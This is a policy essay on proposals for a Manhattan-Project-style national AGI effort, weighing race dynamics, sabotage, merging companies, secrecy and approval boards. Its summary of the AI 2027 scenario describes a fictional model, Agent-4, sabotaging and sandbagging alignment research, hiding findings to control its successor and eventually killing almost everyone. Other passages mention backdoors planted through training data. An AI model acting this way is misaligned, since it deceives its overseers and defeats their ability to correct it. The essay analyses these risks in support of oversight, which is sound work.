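The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, with British and Canadian help. Several American writers and officials have called for something similar for AGI. They usually mean that the government would pay for some of the work, protect it from spies and take some control of it from the companies. That could help model-by-model alignment if someone in the project had the authority to hold a model back and the project was far enough ahead of its rivals for them to use it. The three main proposals, made in 2024 and 2025, differ widely on who would have that authority.

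### Who would decide that a model is safe enough

The best-known case comes from *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024). Aschenbrenner had worked on alignment at OpenAI, and his alignment plan is close to Bowman's. His first step is to align systems somewhat more capable than people, and *Superalignment*, one of the essays in the series, explains how people might do this. They can often judge work they could not have produced, and AI assistants can direct them to the one suspicious line in a million lines of code. They can also hope that a model trained to be honest on questions people can check will stay honest on questions they cannot. Aschenbrenner and his colleagues had studied something similar by having a small model supervise a larger one. The larger model did better than its supervisor, though not as well as it could have.

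Aschenbrenner thought this would probably work for the first such systems. The next stage scared him, because AI could go from roughly human level to vastly superhuman in less than a year. Developers might then need to delay by perhaps six months to be surer of safety, or move much of their computing power to alignment research. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that only a comfortable lead would let them do so. With a two-year lead, the US could give up some of that time, but a two-month lead, he wrote, would leave "no margin at all for safety".

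In 2026, researchers measured an American lead much closer to two months than to two years. If China moves at nine-tenths of the usual American speed, a six-month American delay would shrink Epoch's average gap from seven months to 1.6. Aschenbrenner's project would therefore have to lengthen the lead before anyone could slow down in the way he wanted. He thought the most urgent step was to stop China from stealing American research.

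Aschenbrenner did not want companies to decide when to slow down. He complained that none of them had shown much willingness to make sacrifices for safety, and in *The Project* he objected to giving any chief executive sole command of what might be the most powerful weapon ever built. He expected the companies and the government to form something like a joint venture by 2027 or 2028, perhaps with a relationship like Boeing's with the Defense Department.

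He imagined the leaders of this project looking at ambiguous alignment measurements and wondering whether to delay the next training run by three months, just as they hear that China has stolen the current model. But he did not say which official would decide, or what evidence would be enough. He asked for "a sane chain of command" and suggested that the Senate confirm the key officials, since even the vice president had not known about the original Manhattan Project. He admitted that he was not confident the government would be competent, but he expected startups to be worse.

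In November 2024, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made an AGI project the first of its 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It asked Congress to fund AI, cloud and data-centre companies through multi-year contracts, as a comment on *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024) noted. It also wanted the Pentagon to give the project priority for supplies. The commission stressed partnerships with companies but proposed no specific investment strategy, according to a news report reposted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI* (2024).

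The commission attached no alignment plan to the recommendation and gave nobody the job of deciding whether a model was safe enough to build on. The contractors, whom the government would have been paying to reach AGI first, would presumably have kept that decision. A year later the commission seems to have turned its attention to other technologies, and its 2025 recommendations included a national goal for quantum computing by 2030.

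*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) proposes the fullest set of safeguards for such a project. Harris and Harris work at Gladstone AI, a company that studies AI and national security, and interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year. Under their proposal, several leaders, each responsible for a different concern such as strategy, security or control of the AI, would have to approve any training run that could produce dangerous abilities before it began. A full-time official with deep technical knowledge would watch for loss of control, have some authority over development, and report directly to the head of the project. Researchers who disagreed with their managers would have legal protection and a direct line to the people overseeing the work. The project would also need to be able to halt development after a serious security breach, if oversight was failing,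 or if evidence suggested that superintelligence would be too hard to control.

Harris and Harris did not specify how many people would have to sign off or which decisions would require their approval, and these details could matter a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three leaders would wrongly approve an unsafe model 30% of the time and wrongly block a safe one 10% of the time.

| Rule | Unsafe models approved | Safe models blocked |
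|---|---|---|
| One leader decides | 30% | 10% |
| Two of three must approve | 22% | 3% |
| All three must approve | 3% | 27% |

Requiring all three signatures is by far the safest rule, but it delays more than a quarter of the safe models, and officials worried about China will notice the delays first. The figures hold only if the leaders make their mistakes independently. If they all read the same audit, three signatures may provide little more protection than one.

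The same report names the Department of Energy as the most likely owner of the project, because of its experience with supercomputers, security and nuclear non-proliferation. But most of the specialists Harris and Harris consulted did not think the government could run the work day to day. It would supervise while companies built the models, so the officials giving approval would depend on those companies for much of their evidence. Harris and Harris therefore wanted officials to talk directly to researchers, and complained that some companies use their policy teams to filter what the government hears. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) instead considers direct government control and proposes seven safety features for it.

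Harris and Harris took the possibility of failure more seriously than the commission did. Alignment researchers typically told them in private that the chance of losing control of superintelligence was between 10% and 80%, though this range comes from only 12 people. Harris and Harris were optimistic that such a project could solve the problem well enough, but they wanted it to favour narrow tools until researchers could control broader systems, and to keep open the option of never building superintelligence. To gain time, they proposed that the US actively delay China's progress, though they blacked out most of the details.

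None of the three plans was in operation by late 2026. Trump had chosen someone to lead a government Super Intelligence Force, but competing companies were still building America's frontier models.

### Whether the case for racing defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accepted two assumptions that supporters of a race seem to need: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. They argued that anyone who believes both should be afraid to race.

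Their most important argument concerns war. If Chinese leaders thought that an American superintelligence could disable their nuclear weapons, they would have a strong reason to attack the data centres before it was ready. Katzke and Futerman saw only three ways for the US to avoid this danger:

- China might not understand what was at stake, but then the US would have no need to race.
- The US might hide how far it had got. Katzke and Futerman thought this unlikely, and everyone Harris and Harris consulted agreed that China would notice the electricity use of such a project.
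- China might think it had a good chance of winning. That requires a close race, in which the US has no spare time for safety.

A serious problem for Aschenbrenner is that the two-year lead that would let Americans slow down is also the lead most likely to provoke an attack. He saw the danger and proposed that once the US was clearly going to win, it should promise not to interfere in China's affairs and offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. But China would have to trust a promise that the US would soon be powerful enough to break. The offer might be more believable if the US made it earlier, while China could still respond to a breach.

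I think Katzke and Futerman were too quick to treat a US lead as either dangerously long or useless. A lead of six or nine months might leave time for a few careful steps while Chinese leaders still hoped to catch up. Those leaders would probably be most likely to attack if they expected the lead to become permanent, and that expectation would depend on recursive self-improvement as well as the lead's length.

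Katzke and Futerman also argued that the assumption of a decisive advantage makes loss of control more likely. Rivals would notice slow progress and either catch up or intervene, so the advantage would probably have to come from a very rapid increase in capability, which would leave little time to find new ways to control each model. Even if the US kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower American institutions as easily as foreign armies. Harris and Harris shared this last worry, but thought early checks on the project's leaders could reduce the danger, and that it would be worse if China won.

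A government could accept all these warnings and still race. Katzke and Futerman gave an example in which the US sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the US does not. If American leaders think a Chinese victory is as bad as losing control, they will build it. The example leaves out the option of building it more slowly. Suppose six more months of checks would cut the risk of losing control from 10% to 6%. If the two outcomes are still considered equally bad, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance that China wins during those six months is below about 4%.

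Katzke and Futerman proposed an agreement with China as a way out of the race. They described the race as a trust dilemma, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum later did, and illustrated it with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 1 if both race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for being the only one to hold back. (Their printed table, read in the usual order, swaps the last two values, but only this order fits their description.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that the other will do the same, so verification can be far from perfect. The threshold is low mostly because mutual restraint is worth 10, which is only an illustrative value. It rises to 50% if mutual restraint is worth 3, and to 83% if it is worth 2.2, in which case the two states would need very good inspections.

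Katzke and Futerman thought inspections were feasible because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that look different from those for ordinary AI. That is harder to believe since DeepSeek released R1. Companies train frontier models as commercial products, often on the same kinds of chips they use to serve customers, and DeepSeek needed only about 500 chips to turn its base model into R1. Inspectors might find the large training runs but miss the smaller ones that add dangerous abilities. Katzke and Futerman acknowledged that more efficient training would make a treaty harder to verify.

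Aschenbrenner had another objection to treaties. He argued that the arms reductions of the 1980s were stable because both sides kept thousands of nuclear weapons and a small violation gained little, whereas in AI a secret lead of a few months might be decisive. No national security professional Harris and Harris spoke to took cooperation with China seriously, and they thought chips that could reliably monitor an agreement were years away.

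These objections are stronger against a ban on superintelligence than against a shared waiting period. If both countries agreed to wait 90 days after each new model and China cheated once, it would gain at most about three months, which a seven-month American lead could absorb. A years-long ban would let a country that cheated successfully gain much more, so the two governments could begin with the shorter commitment while they improved their inspections.

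Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and the president of the Future of Life Institute, objected to the commission's proposal in November 2024. He argued that nobody knows how to control AGI, so the first country to build it would lose control along with everyone else rather than gain the power it hoped for. He wanted the US to build narrower AI tools that people could control.

Supporters of model-by-model alignment would reply that they are trying to supply the missing control before the systems become too powerful. Aschenbrenner can partly rely on this reply. Harris and Harris can rely on it more, because they would let the project stop if control looked too difficult. The commission cannot rely on it, because it recommended acquiring AGI without saying how anyone would keep control of it.

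*Against Aschenbrenner* adds that predicting an inevitable race can help start one. It also argues that Aschenbrenner did not properly consider a pause, and that he was too pessimistic about international cooperation and too optimistic about avoiding nuclear war. Aschenbrenner insisted that he was mainly describing what governments would do. But he also urged the US to win, so an official in Beijing has little reason to separate his forecast from his advice.

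### What the threat of sabotage does to slow work

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would invite China to sabotage it before it succeeded. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They expected any state that saw a rival trying to dominate through AI to try to stop it. The state could begin by spying, move on to cyberattacks that quietly spoil training runs, and eventually bomb data centres. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

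Harris and Harris, who had corresponded with Hendrycks, agreed that each country might keep sabotaging the other's projects, but warned that this balance could be unstable. They also pointed out that leaving AI to private companies would not remove the danger, since companies are easier to attack.

A careful project would be exposed to sabotage for longer. Suppose it stops for nine months just before handing research over to AI, and China has a 3% chance each month of successfully attacking it. The chance of a successful attack during the stop is about 24%, compared with about 6% for a two-month stop. The AI Futures Project's plan is especially exposed because it puts the longest stop at the point where a model is capable enough to frighten a rival but developers don't yet trust it to help with their defence.

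Sabotage could also make checks on a model less reliable. A former Israeli cyber operative told Harris and Harris that the worst outcome would be an American superweapon with a Chinese or Russian back door, which a spy could plant through the training data. If auditors then found strange behaviour, they would have to work out whether it came from ordinary misalignment or from an attack. They might blame a spy for a fault in the training method and leave the fault in place for the next model. An attack that altered the training logs or the saved versions of a model could prevent them from finding the cause.

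But the same threat could give Americans a reason to slow down. If they expect China to attack a sudden push for superintelligence, a slower project that China can observe may be safer than a fast one. In the nine-month example, if inspections convinced Chinese officials that the project had stopped, and this cut the monthly chance of an attack from 3% to 1%, the total risk would fall from 24% to about 9%.

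The pause would work only if Chinese officials could see it. From outside, a secret project checking its models looks much like one racing to finish. The US would need to show that it had stopped without revealing how its models work. This is difficult, though inspectors could learn something from electricity use or from which jobs were running on the chips. The secrecy that supporters of a Manhattan Project want for security could therefore remove the protection a pause might provide.

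### What happened when the first race was over

Scientists on the original Manhattan Project also debated a catastrophic risk. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might start a runaway nuclear reaction and burn the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe checked the calculation and soon found reasons why this would not happen. The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the project's scientific leaders, told her they would have stopped if the chance had been greater than about three in a million. Katzke and Futerman quoted his remark to her about that choice: "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis". Bethe later disputed her account and said the reaction had never been a real possibility.

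Harris and Harris's lowest typical estimate for losing control of superintelligence, 10%, is more than 30,000 times Compton's supposed limit. The two numbers rest on very different evidence, because Bethe could use well-tested physics to answer one question about one device, while the AI researchers were guessing about systems that did not exist. Further alignment work might also lower the researchers' estimates. But a national AGI project could still set a limit on acceptable risk in advance. Otherwise, its leaders would have to decide how much risk to accept after they had spent hundreds of billions of dollars and finished the model.

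The physicists who stayed calm about the risk of igniting the atmosphere still hurried because of Germany. Aschenbrenner thought those years showed that governments start too late. In 1939, Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Leo Szilárd had helped write, but months later the first government committee gave Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research. The US began a full-scale effort in December 1941, and Szilárd believed that officials had lost at least a year.

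Germany gave up at about the same time. According to the historian Mark Walker, German army officials concluded by early 1942 that nuclear weapons would not affect the outcome of the war, and returned the research to civilian institutes. German scientists continued fairly small-scale work on reactors. The Americans found out in late 1944, when the Alsos intelligence mission captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

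The American project did not slow down after Germany surrendered in May 1945. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory at Los Alamos, testified in 1954 that his staff had never worked harder to speed it up than in the period after the surrender. The US was still at war with Japan, and officials wanted to test a bomb before President Truman met Stalin at Potsdam that July. As early as May 1943, the committee overseeing the project had discussed dropping the first bomb on the Japanese fleet, partly because Japan would learn less than Germany from one that failed to explode.

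Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist in the British team, left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that the Germans had abandoned their bomb. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to leave for reasons of conscience. In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he remembered General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, saying over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, though he was writing 40 years after that dinner. He also recalled why others had stayed. Many wanted to know whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. It is easy to imagine people in an AI company staying for similar reasons today.

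In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), Haydn Belfield, then a Cambridge researcher, compared Szilárd's mistake with Daniel Ellsberg's. Ellsberg worked on nuclear war plans at RAND, believing that the Soviet Union was well ahead in long-range missiles. In 1961 he learned that it had four, while the United States had about 40. Belfield argued that both men had helped build terrible weapons because they were wrong about a race, and that secrecy had made the error harder to discover. He warned people working on AI to check whether they are making the same mistake.

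Belfield's warning applies only partly to China. Anyone can test Chinese models, and they are several months behind American ones, whereas Germany had no sizeable bomb programme. But we can't infer from the quality of Chinese models whether Beijing is trying to reach AGI before the US. Chan's testimony suggests that it is not, and American officials could be as wrong about Chinese intentions as Szilárd was about German ones.

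They might also keep racing after they found out. By the end of 1944, the Americans at Los Alamos had fairly good evidence that they had no rival, but they found other reasons to hurry. Similarly, Qian met people in Washington in 2026 who kept finding new things to worry about after accepting that Chinese models were behind. Harris and Harris wanted better intelligence about Chinese AI partly so that the US could choose not to build superintelligence. The experience of the 1940s suggests that this would not be enough unless the project's rules specified how to act on that intelligence.

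People can also keep the habits of a race after the pressure has gone. In the year after Japan announced its surrender, Los Alamos had two fatal criticality accidents, in which plutonium briefly started a chain reaction. On 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian was working alone at night when he dropped a metal brick onto a plutonium core. He died 25 days later. In May 1946, Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold apart two halves of the shell around the same core when it slipped. He died nine days later. Los Alamos then required such experiments to be done by remote control instead of by hand. Its managers could have made this change earlier, and after the surrender the war was no longer forcing them to save time.

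An AGI project with a long lead could make the same mistake if it kept the short audits and informal approvals it had adopted when China was close behind. It would also be less likely to learn from an accident. Slotin's accident produced a blue flash that everyone in the room saw, but a model could sabotage the research on its successor without leaving any sign.

Congress could address some of this in the law that sets up the project. For example, the law could require a 60-day check of each new model while the measured lead is below nine months, and a 120-day check once it rises above that. An outside body would measure the lead, and the project's leaders would need a vote in Congress to shorten a check. They could still exaggerate the Chinese threat to win that vote, but they would have to make their case to people outside the project, which nobody at Los Alamos had to do in 1944.

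## Whether merging AI companies into one project would leave more time for alignment

If an American company stops for three months to check a model, another American company may overtake it long before a Chinese one does. Congress could prevent this by making every company wait. It could also merge the leading companies into one national project, which would have no rival at home. The project would also have the companies' combined chips, so it might pull further ahead of China and gain more time for alignment.

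Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined this reasoning in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note updated in March 2025. Their best guess was that merging would do more harm than good. They were very unsure of this, but also thought nobody should be very confident that merging would help.

### What a merger would do to the lead

Suppose the second-best American company is one month behind the best, and the best Chinese company is seven months behind. The leader can pause for only about a month before its American rival catches up. If the American companies merged, the combined project could pause for about seven months before the Chinese company caught up.

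Hadshar and Davidson thought this benefit was smaller than it looks, because the government could get much of it by regulating separate companies. Teams inside a single project might also keep competing with each other. And a merger would end some useful competition, because rival companies have reasons to look for faults in each other's models, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

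A merger's effect on the race with China is harder to predict. The longer the American lead, the less the US needs to hurry, so a project that speeds up now might be able to slow down later. Pooling the companies' chips should speed it up. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario, a merger raises the leading company's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. Parrack's estimates imply that 2.5 times as much computing power would make research about 1.6 times as fast.

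Hadshar and Davidson listed several things that could cancel this gain:

- The project would probably be more bureaucratic than the companies, and fewer independent teams might produce fewer new ideas.
- China might merge its own companies in response, perhaps more efficiently than the US.
- China might try to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where American companies get most of their AI chips.
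- Chinese spies might try harder to steal the project's models.

The table roughly estimates how much these reactions could matter. It assumes that the leading American company is 24 months from AGI at its present speed, and that China is seven months behind and moves at 90% of that speed.

| | US reaches AGI after | China reaches AGI after | Time in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merger | 24 months | 34.4 months | 10.4 months |
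| A merger makes the US 1.6 times as fast | 15 months | 34.4 months | 19.4 months |
| The same merger, but China speeds up by a third | 15 months | 25.8 months | 10.8 months |
| The US loses three months to reorganisation, then moves 1.25 times as fast, and China speeds up by a third | 22.2 months | 25.8 months | 3.6 months |

In the second row, China reaches AGI no later than it would have without the merger. American researchers get nine more months with an AGI-level model before China has one, but nine fewer months to prepare for it. Hadshar and Davidson thought safety work is especially valuable between human-level AI and superintelligence, so they would probably count this as a gain. In the third row, the gap between the two countries is almost the same as without a merger, and both reach AGI about nine months sooner. In the bottom row, the US would have been much better off not merging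 the companies.

Even 19 months would help only if the project paused for some of them. Hadshar and Davidson warned that a government that had merged the companies to beat China might find it politically harder to pause at the crucial time, even with a longer lead. Officials who had told Congress that the US must win would have to explain why the project had stopped while it was ahead. This is probably the most serious objection to merging for anyone who wants to use the time for alignment.

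### Why Hadshar and Davidson leaned against it

They could not tell whether a merger would intensify the race with China overall, though they guessed it would. They decided against merging mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project would have no American competitor with the skill and motive to expose its abuses. It would also have less reason to sell its best models to outsiders, and it would work more closely with the White House. A small group inside the project could more easily keep the most capable AI for itself, or secretly make the AI loyal to the group, and then use it to seize permanent control of the country.

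How much weight this deserves depends partly on how likely a misaligned AI is to take over. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, but acknowledged that many people put it higher. Suppose a merger would cut the risk of an AI takeover by an eighth and raise the risk of a permanent dictatorship from 3% to 5%. The merger would then add two percentage points of dictatorship risk, and remove one point of takeover risk if that risk starts at 8% or five points if it starts at 40%. Someone who shares their fear of dictatorship but thinks a takeover is more likely could therefore support a merger. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the merger in this example does more good than harm only when the takeover risk starts above 16%. Hadshar and Davidson doubted that merging would reduce the takeover risk by much.

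They also said they would change their minds if the government could protect one project from Chinese spies but not several, if regulation would fail to restrain separate companies, or if China could not speed up because it lacks chips. The last of these seems plausible, given how little computing power Huawei produces compared with Nvidia.

Hadshar and Davidson were not convinced that a merger is inevitable, though some people think it is and want the US to plan a good one early. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, for example, two projects could split the revenue and both cover their costs. The government can also get involved without merging the companies. In June 2026, senior Trump administration officials had reportedly discussed acquiring stakes in major AI companies, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. A stake might give the government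 some influence, but the companies would still be racing each other.

Hadshar and Davidson thought the quality of the arrangement mattered much more than the number of projects. Either a well-regulated group of companies or a well-run national project could be safer than a bad version of the other.

### The two endings of AI 2027

*AI 2027* gives the most detailed picture of such a merger. It is a month-by-month scenario with two endings, based partly on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Its writers published it in April 2025, when they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, though their median forecasts were somewhat later.

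In the story, China merges its AI efforts first. In mid-2026 it begins to gather its best researchers around a company called DeepCent, while the leading American company, OpenBrain, still has domestic rivals. By September 2027, OpenBrain has built Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. DeepCent, which has used a stolen American model to speed up its research, is two months behind.

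OpenBrain's safety team then finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging alignment research. When researchers add random noise to copies of the model, the copies do better on some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been doing them badly on purpose. Tools that read its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover when it has no reason to. None of this is conclusive. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government responds by setting up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee the project. The committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

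In the "race" ending, the oversight committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but leave Agent-4 misaligned. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. China falls three months behind and offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why the US should stop when it is winning. In 2030 the AI systems kill almost everyone.

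In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate and brings in outside alignment researchers. It also questions several copies separately, and they contradict each other. The researchers work out that Agent-4 has been hiding discoveries about how AI systems work so that it can use them to control its successor. OpenBrain shuts it down and goes back to an earlier design that reasons in English, which people can read.

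The merger comes only after this. The president uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to close the AGI projects of the five next-largest American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The companies' leaders cooperate in return for a place in the merged project. OpenBrain's computing power rises from twice DeepCent's to about five times as much, and OpenBrain builds a series of safer models.

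| Model | Date | Speed-up of AI research | Alignment and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Up to 70 times | Misaligned, and people cannot read its reasoning |
| Safer-1 | October 2027 | 20 times | Misaligned, but people can read its reasoning |
| Safer-2 | January 2028 | About the same as Agent-4 | Aligned, and people can read its reasoning |
| Safer-3 | February 2028 | 200 times | Harder to read, so researchers rely on a safety case |
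| Safer-4 | April 2028 | Superintelligent | AI systems wrote most of the tests and the safety case |

This is model-by-model alignment with a new model about every two months. The early steps work because researchers can compare what a model thinks with what they wanted it to think. They train many misaligned versions before they find a method that produces Safer-2. The later steps depend much more on the judgement of AI systems, although a mistake at that stage would be almost impossible to undo. Bowman wanted developers to tolerate less error as their models became more capable, but OpenBrain arguably tolerates more.

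The merger also does less for safety than its place in the hopeful ending suggests. OpenBrain has already stopped using Agent-4 for most purposes when the president merges the companies, and by December the pause has used up its whole two-month lead. The extra chips put it ahead again by February, and the president then chooses to try to defeat China outright. When some alignment researchers beg for more time to check Safer-4, the project refuses because DeepCent is too close. Hadshar and Davidson had worried that a merged project would find it hard to pause, and this one does, even though an earlier pause saved everyone's lives.

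The two endings start with the same misaligned model and the same ambiguous evidence, and two people changing their votes would turn one decision into the other. But humans keep control in the slowdown ending only because several other things go well:

- Agent-4 neither escapes nor ruins the rebuilding work, even though OpenBrain uses it to help train Safer-1.
- A model that reasons in readable English is capable enough to keep OpenBrain in the race.
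- Researchers find a training method that really aligns a model within about three months of being able to read its reasoning.
- The leaders of the rival companies accept the merger without fighting it in court.
- China does not use the pause to get decisively ahead, partly because American cyberattacks slow DeepCent by 25% and later by 40%.

A seven-month lead, which is closer to the real average, would make the last of these easier because a two-month pause would use up only part of the lead. The others would be just as uncertain.

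Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first because they found it most plausible. They then wrote the slowdown ending by looking for the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. Because it was an attempt to imagine success, it is weak evidence that a real merger would succeed. They preferred its decision to slow down but did not endorse many of its other choices. They do recommend their later scenario, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which the US and Chinese governments make a deal to hold back a superintelligence that would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Axios reported that they wanted several companies in several countries to advance slowly under that deal instead of racing in secret.

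### What secrecy protects and what it hides

A single project would give spies fewer targets. Suppose three American companies have equally good models, and each has a 15% chance of losing its best model to China in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one company loses its model is 39%. A merged project with a 15% chance would be much safer, and the government's help might lower the risk further.

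But China would have more reason to attack a merged project. Hadshar and Davidson expected more serious attacks, perhaps before the project had finished building its defences. If these attacks raised the chance of theft to 39%, the security benefit of merging would be gone. A very large project might also have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies. They thought a merger was more likely to keep models away from weaker thieves, such as criminal groups, than from China.

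Protecting a model from theft mostly means protecting its weights, the file of numbers that makes it work. Alignment researchers could study the results of an audit without having a copy of the weights. But a government that classifies the project may also restrict the audits, the training methods and the staff.

In *AI 2027*, national-security framing does a lot of damage before any companies merge. OpenBrain's contract with the Defense Department requires security clearances for everyone who works on its models. Fearing leaks, the company sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect political views, and people who sympathise with AI safety, but it misses one spy. OpenBrain had also promised to show its models to Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it decides that this covers only public releases. The institute therefore doesn't see the models that matter most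 for model-by-model alignment, the ones OpenBrain uses internally to build their successors.

By the autumn, the project has only about ten researchers with at least a year's experience of working out how to align superhuman AI. Their many AI assistants can run experiments quickly, but the researchers cannot trust them to tell a real solution from one that only looks good, so human judgement limits the pace of the work. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside experts, which increases the project's expertise about five times. Hundreds more researchers join over the following months.

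Besides adding labour, the newcomers come from different schools of thought, so they are less likely to overlook the same things. Several tests are little better than one if they all miss the same problems. Ten people who have the same managers, read the same classified reports and cannot discuss their work with anyone else may well design such tests.

OpenBrain vets the outsiders very quickly, which a real project might not manage. The company's own employees had two months to get clearances, and officials had to hurry to meet even that deadline. If outside researchers took as long, they would start work just as a two-month lead ran out. A project could avoid this delay by clearing a reserve of researchers before it needed them. It could also let some of them routinely audit every model, much as embedded evaluators do inside a company.

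A merger also puts researchers from rival companies in one project, under the same secrecy rules. Before it, they might test OpenBrain's models and publish what they found. Afterwards, they could lose their jobs or even be prosecuted for giving a warning. Hadshar and Davidson thought this would make it easier to build hidden loyalties into a model without anyone noticing. In *AI 2027*, the public learns that Agent-4 may be misaligned only because somebody breaks the rules and leaks the information. Without that leak, the committee that votes to slow down might never have existed.

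According to Axios, Kokotajlo has since argued that AI companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", so that outside groups can check their work. This would help alignment researchers, but also competitors. In *AI 2027*, many of OpenBrain's most valuable methods are simple enough for a spy to explain in conversation.

Giving away those methods would matter less under a verified agreement with China, because neither side would be trying to get ahead. Rodriguez and Cox summarised the AI Futures Project's view that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. But the forecasters gave such an agreement only a 5–20% chance. Without one, a merged project could still publish its testing methods and results while keeping its training methods secret. Outsiders could not repeat the tests, but they could point out weak ones.

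### A board that can refuse a training run

Hadshar and Davidson had not seen a design for a single project that seemed robust enough. They asked what would stop such a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it became very powerful. The same question applies to safety rules if officials believe China is about to win.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse answers mainly with law. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts and give it the power to forbid the training of a larger model or the use of a finished one in research. The project's staff would have to come back to the board several times for each model:

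- before the main training run;
- after that run, before they fine-tune the model;
- before anyone uses the model inside the project;
- before the model gets access to new systems, data or computing power.

Each time, they would have to present a safety case, and the project could go ahead only if a supermajority of the board agreed. If nobody could write a convincing safety case, the project would have to wait. Hastings-Woodhouse thought this was likely with very advanced models and concluded that the project should expect pauses.

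A different voting rule alone would have changed *AI 2027*. OpenBrain expected worried researchers to prove that Agent-4 was dangerous, and six of the committee's ten votes were enough to keep using it. If continuing had required a two-thirds majority, or seven votes, the committee would have stopped using Agent-4 in both endings.

Hastings-Woodhouse also wanted to separate the people who estimate risks from the people who decide whether to accept them. A risk-monitoring team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at every checkpoint and look several steps ahead, but it would not manage the project. A separate office would track China's progress, because the people building AGI might exaggerate that progress to justify going faster. The project would also limit how much its own AI could speed up research, which Agent-4 made as much as 70 times as fast. Even at 30 times the speed, people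 might need to do 30 times as much reviewing to keep up.

Some of these powers could only make the project more cautious. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run immediately, though a longer stop would need approval from more senior people. The president could also order an immediate stop. But if the dispute reached the board, the board would make the final decision on whether to restart.

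A president who wanted to continue in an emergency would therefore have to break the law, persuade Congress to change it, or change the board, which might be the easiest. Hastings-Woodhouse suggested appointing the board's members the way the US appoints those of its nuclear safety boards. On one of these, the president nominates up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no party can have more than three seats. The law would also need to prevent a president from dismissing members who voted to wait, or from leaving their seats empty.

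The board might also lower its safety standards without anyone overruling it. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledged that fear of falling behind could unintentionally affect how much risk its members accept. Suppose they would normally reject a model with a 2% chance of catastrophe. After a briefing on Chinese progress, they might decide that 5% was reasonable and believe they had followed the rules. This would be harder if Congress required them to publish their limit before the project trained the model and to publicly explain any later change.

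### A project that only trains base models

Hadshar and Davidson suggested making a single project safer by limiting it to pre-training models and testing them for safety. Pre-training is the expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The project would then have to share models almost as good as its best with several private companies, which would fine-tune them and sell access to the public.

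If only one project could train larger base models, American companies would no longer push each other to train them too soon. The project would have no customers to win, so it could spend longer on testing. The companies would still compete to make useful products from the base models. They would also have good reasons to look for faults in those models, which would restore some of the outside checking that a merger removes.

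This design has a weakness that became clearer when DeepSeek quickly turned its base model into R1. If private companies can add major abilities that quickly, they can keep racing after pre-training ends, and the project's tests of the base model may not reveal the dangers of the finished one. The government would need to require another audit after fine-tuning and set rules for which models, whether the project's or the companies', could help build the next generation.

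In an emergency, the government could order the project to fine-tune its own models and stop sharing them. The project would already have the chips, the staff and the best models, so it would face no physical obstacle. Hadshar and Davidson admitted that limits on such a project are matters of policy, which a government can reverse more easily than it can recreate competition among separate companies. The companies would at least notice quickly, because they would stop receiving new models and lose money. They might be able to warn the public, but they could not make the project resume sharing.

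### A project that several countries control

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, looked for restraints outside the US and, in *An international project to develop AGI*, proposed a project modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which many countries jointly ran communications satellites. The founders would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. Members would agree not to train models above a certain size without the project's permission.

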